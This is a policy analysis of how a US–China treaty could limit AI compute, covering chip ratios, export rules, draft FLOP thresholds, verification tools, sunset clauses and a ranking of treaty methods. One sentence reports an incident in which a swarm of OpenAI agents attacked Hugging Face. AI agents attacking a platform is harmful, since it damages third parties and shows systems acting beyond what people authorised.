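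Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries, so the US–China ratio depends on whether an analyst assigns those chips to the country where they sit, the owner's country or the user's country. Any count also goes out of date quickly, because world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a six-month-old count misses almost half of the current total.

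In April 2026, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan estimated in AI Frontiers that the United States had 9 to 12 times as much compute as China. Later figures are somewhat lower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, used 9 to 1 in October, and Dan Wang gave roughly 7 to 1 in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The difference may come from how compute was counted rather than from any Chinese gain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the Chinese total implied by the smuggling estimate.

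Wang estimates that the American lead in models is much smaller, at six to nine months. Parrack argues that the compute gap will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers across its economy.

### Ratios in American export policy

Starting in 2022, the Biden administration tried to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The second Trump administration has returned to an older approach of selling China technology somewhat behind that of the United States. In January 2026 it issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the rules could allow as many as 2 million sales.

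A quota that lets Chinese customers buy half as many H200s as American customers is generous, because China has about a tenth of America's compute. Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, and count each H200 as one H100, since their processing power is about the same. If American customers bought 4 million H200s and Chinese customers bought 2 million, the American stock would grow by a fifth and the Chinese stock would double. The ratio would drop from 10:1 to 6:1. The real drop would be smaller, because American customers also buy newer chips that the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China.

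Phillips-Robins and Tan would aim for a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1 and allow exports only of chips that match what China can make in quantity. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants the government to approve exports only while American data-centre compute is at least 10 times China's. The April estimates leave it unclear whether his rule would allow sales. If Parrack's or Wang's figure is right, the government would have to block them all.

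Moolenaar suggested that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial work, and that one mistake would distort a full year of sales. Moolenaar's floor is far more unequal than the 10 to 6 naval ratio of 1922, but it would apply only to American exports. China would not have to consent to it and could still narrow the gap with its own chips.

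In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against the renting of American chips abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences. The rule could greatly change the ratio of American to Chinese compute, though it doesn't set one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, projects the gap under two American policies, dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

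| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China struggles to expand chip production | Ratio in 2030 if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce controls on smuggling and remote access, and withdraw H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two is most likely. But the range for 2030 is 3 to 17, so neither government can know how much a ratio fixed today would benefit it in four years.

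### What the draft agreements would limit

The American export rules concern national compute totals, while the draft international agreements mostly limit single training runs. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could make models more capable without more compute.

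Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so 16 of them at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²².

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and room for others. The two countries would have equal standing on the council and the same thresholds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they accept this because they think a race would be more dangerous. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

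*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals. Four of the eight concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. Scher and colleagues give numbers, as do three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

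| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Licence or monitoring needed above | Ban on processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s |

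Each of these thresholds applies to a training run or a computer system, whichever country it is in. None sets a national share, so how much compute a country may own in total remains open. Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al. also want to cap chip production, which would raise the question of national shares much sooner.

The highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest, so whether a limit would affect anyone today depends on which one is chosen. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues would forbid another run of that size. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, so a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped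 them.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten also consider how small a data centre must be for inspectors to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that satellites can usually spot. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a hotel, and an entire installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the owner actively hides it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

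The 16-chip limit is far too low for satellites to check, so enforcing it would depend on registering existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory. Tracking new chips is feasible for now because so few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20 million AI chips produced so far have no traceable owner.

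They treat verification purely as a technical question and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also expect verification to get harder, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The compute threshold would have to keep falling to cover equally dangerous models, and the smaller training runs could be done in smaller buildings, which are harder to detect.

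### When the limits would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how parties should relax such a limit. He assumes the same upper limit on training compute for every party, again without national shares, and that the parties would raise it in steps as AI became safer. He looked at eight arms control and environmental agreements or groups of agreements, and found none that defined the conditions under which it would end completely. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied party could leave.

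Finke recommends a first term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree to the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so the parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

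The plan avoids defining "safe enough" now, while experts disagree about it. But Finke acknowledges that with a fixed date, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand. A government that wants the limit to end could also refuse every proposed condition and every extension.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

OpenAI has suggested measuring the models themselves. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score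 means better prediction.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward and can gain skills that a text-prediction score does not capture.

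Unlike a FLOP threshold, a perplexity limit would count gains from better algorithms. It would not assign national shares either. The proposal is for companies, so it would limit both countries only if Chinese companies joined. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that important groups may not take up the idea of slowing AI development until at least one of the two governments treats it as a possibility.

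### Whether China would accept second place

Simon Goldstein and Salib argue that China will refuse a deal that leaves it permanently second. To get China's agreement, they propose that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, then trade that threat for a deal in which both countries slow down. The United States would use its chip controls as a bargaining tool.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, takes nearly the opposite position. She wants safety talks kept separate from economic competition, with the modest aim of letting each side see what the other fears and how it is responding. She notes that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Threats of throttling would seem to confirm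 that warning. But the Commerce Department issued its November rule only days before Trump met Xi, and the meeting went ahead, so pressure over chips does not necessarily end the talks.

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government said that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposed using technological monopolies to hold other countries back. It did not call for equal amounts of compute. The initiative supports Goldstein and Salib's view that China would reject an openly lower rank, but it does not show that China would reject every agreement under which it had fewer chips.

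Arms control precedents may also appeal less to Beijing than to Washington. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the American commentator Mark Beall recalls a conversation with a Chinese counterpart, in which Beall remarked that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years to learn to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one unnamed person's remark, but Gorbachev's experience with START I supports it somewhat.

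### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first agreement on AI between the two countries' leaders, which was limited to keeping any decision to use nuclear weapons under human rather than AI control (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*). Official talks on AI safety then lapsed until 2026.

At their September 2026 meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xinhua, China's official news agency, has not fully adopted the term. In its account of their next meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump speaks of "super intelligence" and Xi of "artificial intelligence".

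That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase the United States and the Soviet Union wrote into START I. Xi said the relationship rested on "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

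US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Xinhua mentions neither agreement.

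None of these agreements limits chips, training runs or total compute. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open when the leaders left Shenzhen.

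## Which treaty methods could work for AI compute

To compare the methods, suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, a ratio close to the April 2026 estimates. A unit can be any fixed number of H100-equivalents. The growth rates below are also invented, except those from a named source or from the estimate that world AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### Ceilings and growth rules

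Each rule in the table applies the same number to both countries. The results assume that China's compute grows by 50 percent a year wherever the rule allows it.

| Rule | United States after five years | China after five years | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 76 | 1.3 | 24 |
| Equal ceiling of 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal growth of 20 percent a year | 249 | 25 | 10 | 224 |
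| Equal additions of 10 units a year | 150 | 60 | 2.5 | 90 |

A ceiling of 100 would freeze the United States at once and let China increase its stock tenfold, which would take just under six years. Under a ceiling of 40, the United States would have to remove 60 units, while China could quadruple its stock. By its own count, the Warsaw Pact accepted a proportionally larger cut in tanks in 1990, but Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and no American government has shown a similar wish to own fewer AI chips.

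A ceiling of 200 would not constrain the United States at first, much as the high limit on sea-launched cruise missiles barely constrained it in 1991. But if American compute grew as fast as the world total has, it would double and reach the ceiling in about seven months.

Equal percentage growth would keep the ratio at 10 to 1 and widen the gap from 90 units to about 224. China would have to accept second place for as long as the rule lasted, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

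Equal cuts in missiles make the ratio worse for the lagging state, but equal additions of compute would improve it. If each state added 10 units a year, China's stock would double in the first year and the American stock would grow by a tenth. American officials could point out that the gap stayed at 90 units, and Chinese officials that the ratio fell from 10 to 2.5 after five years. But American growth would have to drop from perhaps 230 percent a year to 10 percent, so the leading state would have to give up far more under this rule too.

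The ceilings and the percentage growth rule would also need an agreed count of existing chips. Governments would have a reason to understate their stocks under a ceiling and to overstate them under the growth rule. A rule allowing equal additions would require counting only new chips. That should be easier because so few factories make them, although estimates of Huawei's output have differed by a factor of four.

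### Freedom to mix training and inference

Companies use compute to train models and to run finished models for users (*inference*). A compute treaty could copy SALT II's freedom to mix. For example, each state could divide up to 100 units of compute between the two uses as it chose, with a limit of 10 on training.

The United States could then train models on 10 units and run them on the other 90. China could match the United States in training from the first day by using all 10 of its units, but it would have nothing left to run models for users. If China split its units evenly between training and inference, it would have half as much compute as the United States for training and an eighteenth as much for inference.

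The inference lead would also help with training, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is the same as inference: the model has to attempt each task many times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites four ways around a limit on training. Developers can fine-tune a finished model, transfer skills from a larger one, enlarge a model after its first training, or use more compute when running the model. The fourth would suit a country with 90 units of inference.

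Letting states choose their own mix of weapons was easier to police with missiles, because a state can't quickly turn a silo into a submarine. A data centre can switch from serving users to training a model with a change of software. Ansari reports that programs that read power use and network traffic have recognised training with 95 percent accuracy, but only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against operators who disguise their work.

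### A threshold for single training runs

A treaty could limit the size of each training run without setting a national total, and both the United States and China could train up to that limit. If all of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents worked on one run at full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours. But the United States could carry out more runs. If it had 100 units of compute and China had 10, and each permitted run occupied one unit for a month, the United States could carry out 100 runs at a time and China 10, so American companies could try ten times as many designs.

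The United States would also keep the models it had already trained, but they would lose their advantage much faster than nuclear test records do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP just over two and a half years earlier.

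Followers may catch up faster than that. A forum post from December 2025, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a gain of up to 60-fold a year, which would close the same gap in little more than a year. A commenter objected that the result depends on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could match those models with unusually little compute, so the sixfold estimate probably fits a typical case better.

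The same progress undermines the threshold. To keep models no more capable than 10²⁵ FLOP can produce today, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 5 × 10²² FLOP within three years. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored site, could do that much training in about five weeks. Starting with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would postpone the problem by about two and a half years but allow more capable models in the meantime.

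According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that this popular threshold is already too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10²⁶ FLOP had failed to cover the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

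In the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN called these figures really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, since small unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. One commenter estimated that matching a leading Claude model would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the newest methods. Another thought that a pause could still work but would have to be shorter, because secret projects would be easier. The 10²⁶ estimate is an outsider's guess, but the first commenter is right that a compute limit depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and that most of Anthropic's models may not have those capabilities.

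Limits on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in a model of how long a task AI can complete. In the model, slower growth in compute slows the growth of AI capability, partly by slowing algorithmic progress. But the model excludes the possibility that AI could keep improving itself through software alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that AI's growing ability to build its successors has driven most of the acceleration since the summer of 2026.

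*My picture of the present in AI*, a less formal estimate, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms and counts compute for experiments as one input to algorithmic progress. If that is right, a national ceiling would slow algorithmic progress more than a training threshold would, because a threshold stops the largest runs but leaves companies free to use all their chips for smaller experiments.

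### Offsets and dated promises

The obvious way to compensate China for a lower ceiling is to relax American chip controls. Suppose China accepted a ceiling of 40 units against 100 for the United States, and could buy 6 units of American chips a year. It would reach its ceiling in five years without making any chips of its own.

Chip sales are a difficult concession because they supply the same thing that the treaty limits. The freeze on Pacific bases made Japan's smaller fleet safer, whereas chip sales would only bring China up to its lower ceiling sooner. The United States could also stop selling at any time, so China would want most of the chips early. The United States would want to spread the deliveries out, because chips keep working for years after they are delivered. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips imported before the United States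 tightened its controls in 2023.

Neither government has yet treated chip controls as something to trade for AI limits. Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September 2026, but the talks did not cover export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China may also value the chips less than it once did. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that keeping China dependent on American AI technology does not fit Beijing's push for self-reliance. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April, which suggests that chip sales still have some value as an offset, at least until Chinese factories can meet the demand.

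A freeze on new data centres in third countries would look more like the freeze on Pacific bases, but its effect would differ. An American fleet lost strength as it sailed west from Hawaii, while a data centre in Texas can serve a user in Singapore almost as well as a local one. The freeze would help China only if American companies ran short of land or power at home, and it would stop Chinese companies from renting more compute abroad. If China had 3 of its 10 units of compute overseas and the United States had 15 of its 100, the freeze would affect twice as large a share of China's compute as of America's.

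The leading state could instead promise to reduce its stock of AI compute by a fixed date. This would avoid the main weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament article, which sets no deadline. If the United States promised to go from 100 units to 70 in three years, it would have 30 fewer units than it has today. But with growth of 20 percent a year it would otherwise have had 173, so the promise would leave it 103 units below that level. A president could easily announce such a promise, but would probably need Congress to make private companies comply.

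A promise to share compute would require less of states. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could already check a transfer of AI chips, but only if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. The United States has restricted chip sales for four years because it does not tolerate that risk well. Renting China access to American data centres would be safer for the United States, because it could cut off access, but China would depend on its rival throughout.

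### End dates for an unequal limit

Suppose the treaty set ceilings of 100 and 40 units for only three years, with China under the lower one. If China's compute grew by 50 percent a year from 10 units, it would reach about 34 units, and the ceiling would never restrict it. If its compute could double every year, China would reach the ceiling after two years and end the third with 40 units instead of 80.

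A short term would therefore disadvantage China either greatly or not at all, and neither government could be sure which when it signed. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 alone range from 3:1 to 17:1. Koremenos's work suggests that governments choose fixed terms when they face this kind of uncertainty. But the right length would be far shorter than the 10 to 15 years of the main limits on Iran. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's AI compute would otherwise grow almost 400-fold during even a five-year term.

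A no-prejudice clause would require both sides to concede very little. China could accept a limit of 40 without agreeing that it deserved less than 100, and the United States could accept a common training threshold without agreeing to equal totals later. The clause would not prevent a dispute when the treaty's term ended, as Britain, the United States and Japan found in 1935.

### Self-declared limits

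Each government could also announce its own limit. If the United States pledged to keep the growth of its compute below 20 percent a year and China pledged to stay below 60 percent, the ratio would be about 2.4 to 1 after five years, and neither government would have to state that ratio in its pledge.

The nearest current proposal is "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan (2026) recommends in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the phrase and suggests that the two countries exchange methods for testing and containing models. That is much less than a limit on compute, but a limit could take the same parallel form. This form also suits governments that describe their agreements differently. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that after the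 Beijing summit of May 2026, China announced the planned AI dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington issued no matching statement.

American companies have gone further than their government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. As next steps, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan for perplexity limits, under which a company would not cross a limit until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Such pledges would at least be measured the same way, unlike the climate targets of 2014.

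Anthropic has also made some changes on its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows how the company divides its compute, information that a treaty on training and inference would require. A commenter in the thread started by backslashN, citing Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), says that Anthropic has delayed a large training run until January 2027.

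But Amodei tells his American readers that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice their country's lead in AI. Chinese officials can read the same essay and may conclude that the plan is meant to keep China behind.

Outsiders would also struggle to check such pledges. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had invited METR, an American evaluator. A Chinese inspector would probably see less, as would an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory.

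### A shared data centre

The United States and China could put some of their compute into a data centre that they ran together, as Schuman's High Authority ran coal and steel. The size of each contribution would matter as much as the voting rules. If the United States had 100 units and China had 10, and each contributed 5, China would have given half its stock and the United States a twentieth. They would have 95 and 5 units left, a ratio of 19 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. If each contributed a tenth of its stock, the ratio would stay at 10 to 1, but the United States would have supplied 10 of the 11 shared units, so giving China an equal vote over them would be a real concession.

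Harack and colleagues consider pooled resources highly verifiable already, because members of a joint institution can see how it uses them. They give the European Coal and Steel Community as an example of pooling that affected core state interests. But that community covered its members' entire coal and steel industries, while this data centre would leave out 99 of the 110 units. The two governments would also have to agree on a host, which was the sticking point for the enrichment plant proposed to Iran.

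A smaller version might be more useful. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected. It would check claims about secret computations without revealing the secrets. It would give neither country much extra compute, so the ratio of contributions would hardly matter.

### What inspectors can check

Compute is easier to monitor than other parts of AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and that only a few companies have very large numbers of them. But knowing where chips are does not show what they are being used for, and most of the methods above require knowing both.

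Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast already allows for two of the main objections, that developers can spread training over many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Ansari reviews 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. On-chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

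Meters might spread faster than that if the stock of chips kept growing. If it grew 3.3-fold a year, chips made before a given date would be less than a tenth of the total two years later. A treaty that froze the total would remove this advantage, because companies would keep their old, unmetered chips for longer.

Some tools are ready sooner. Inspectors can already visit known data centres, and electricity use gives a rough idea of a site's size. A network of several dozen servers could check a chip's location by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light and the delay therefore limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up this network and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. These tools would help to police a ceiling on large sites, but they would be much less useful for catching an operator who exceeds a training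 threshold while claiming to be serving customers.

Engineers are working on that problem at a small scale. The hardware firm Amodo is testing a system on one rack of Nvidia H200s that repeats parts of a computation to check what the chips did. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests that such systems might prove, for example, that a set of chips is doing only inference. Amodo has a commercial interest in optimism, and a system that works on one rack may not work in a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a more demanding test, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well.

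People can supply evidence that hardware cannot, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points to whistleblower programmes, which have exposed breaches in other sensitive industries. It also warns that it is still hard to measure what the most advanced models can do, which is a problem for any treaty that limits capability directly.

Chinese researchers have begun to help design the checks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, compares verification through human oversight, technical proof and the hardware itself. According to the paper, these approaches vary in maturity and need more testing. If states are more likely to keep rules they helped write, such joint work could matter as much as the technology. The US and Chinese governments have made less progress. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans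 in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how even November's agreement on military AI will work.

### How compute differs from warships and missiles

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty could fix a ratio between navies for nearly fifteen years because battleships took years to build and lasted for decades. If states took two years to negotiate a ceiling on AI compute, the compute they counted at the start would be less than a tenth of the world total by the time they signed.

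Better algorithms also increase what the same chips can do, which a chip count doesn't measure. With a sixfold gain each year, a hidden tenth of a unit of compute could do as much after two years as 3.6 units can today. A navy could not make an old cruiser as capable as six new ones by changing how its crew worked. A small amount of cheating on compute therefore matters more each year, and the treaty would have to become stricter to remain as effective.

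Private companies own most of the chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling annually. Unlike warships, AI compute serves customers, so a limit on it would affect hospitals, software firms and anyone else who uses AI. Companies would have the money and a good reason to lobby against the limit. They might also supply better records than an army would, since data-centre operators already track chips and power use to bill their clients.

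A treaty would also have to settle how to count rented chips, a problem naval negotiators did not face because Japan could not rent American battleships. If the United States owned 100 units and China owned 10, and Chinese companies rented 4 of the American units, the ratio would be 10 to 1 by ownership and about 7 to 1 by use. China would prefer a limit based on ownership, because its rented chips would not count toward its total, and the United States might prefer one based on use.

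Equal wording could help China's government defend a treaty at home, even though the compute ratio is already public. The wording could not hide China's position from anyone who follows the subject, but equal wording has mostly helped governments defend known inequalities to their own publics. China's government could say that it had accepted the same rule as the United States, and that the ratio was an American claim it had never endorsed.

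### Ranking the methods

The table's ranking gives the most weight to whether both governments could defend a method at home and whether it would limit anything dangerous, followed by how soon inspectors could check it. The other columns show what each text would leave unstated.

| Rank | Method | Inequality the text would not mention | Who might overlook it | For how long | What would reveal it |
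|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform training threshold | Older, larger models and the number of parallel runs | The Chinese public | Two to three years for the models, longer for the runs | Many more new models from American companies |
| 2 | Self-declared limits | Weak targets and missing baselines | Legislators and the public in both countries | Until the first reliable count | Chip sales, company accounts and satellite images |
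| 3 | Shared data centre | The much larger stocks outside it | The public and other states | A few months | A comparison with either country's total |
| 4 | Equal additions | How sharply the United States has to slow down | The American public | About a year | China's stock doubling |
| 5 | Equal ceiling with freedom to mix | The American freeze or cut, and the American lead in inference | The American public for the first, the Chinese public for the second | Weeks for a freeze, years for the lead in inference | Cancelled data centres, and wider use of American AI |
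| 6 | Unequal limit with a sunset and a no-prejudice clause | Who will be ahead when it ends | Both governments | Until the end date | New figures for chip production |
| 7 | Offset | Whether the concession is worth the lower limit | Legislators in both countries | Until one side stops delivering | Export licences |
| 8 | Dated promise to reduce or share | Whether the leading state will keep it | The lagging state's public | Until the first date | A missed deadline |
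| 9 | Equal growth | A permanent ratio of 10 to 1 | Hardly anyone | Days | Any published estimate |

A training threshold comes first because the two governments could agree on it without settling how much compute each has. China could train the largest permitted model from the first day, while the United States would keep its larger total compute. The threshold's weakness is that, on the sixfold estimate, a limit starting at 10²⁵ FLOP may become impossible to enforce in about three years, before the technology to check it properly is likely to be ready. The parties would have to begin with human inspectors and whistleblowers, and they would have to review the threshold at least once a year and lower it. If they could not agree to lower it, it would soon limit very little.

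Self-declared limits rank second because the governments could announce them now. They would be safer if each side named a baseline that the other could check, which China's 2035 climate pledge does not do. Even then, either government could drop its pledge as soon as the other fell short.

The shared data centre would limit nothing by itself, but states could verify it today, and its smaller form could make a threshold easier to verify. Equal additions and equal ceilings would limit much more, but they rank lower because the United States would have to make nearly all the early sacrifice, and the vote for the Jackson amendment suggests that Congress might oppose a treaty that let a rival catch up. Equal additions rank slightly above equal ceilings because American officials could at least say that the gap was not shrinking, and because inspectors would need to count only new chips.

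An unequal limit with an end date would be easier for the American government to defend, but China would have to accept a lower limit than the United States. Iran accepted a limit of this kind under heavy sanctions, and China is far less vulnerable to sanctions. A short term and a no-prejudice clause would probably be more useful in a treaty that sets a training threshold.

Offsets worked in 1922 because each navy gave up something different. Relief from chip controls would not be that kind of exchange, and the United States has so far kept it out of the talks. It would rank higher if China offered something that American officials wanted more than their lead in chips. A dated promise ranks below chip-control relief because it would depend on several future governments and on companies that never made the promise. Equal growth ranks last because it gives China the permanent second place that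 equal wording is supposed to make unnecessary, and dividing one country's limit by the other's is enough to show this.
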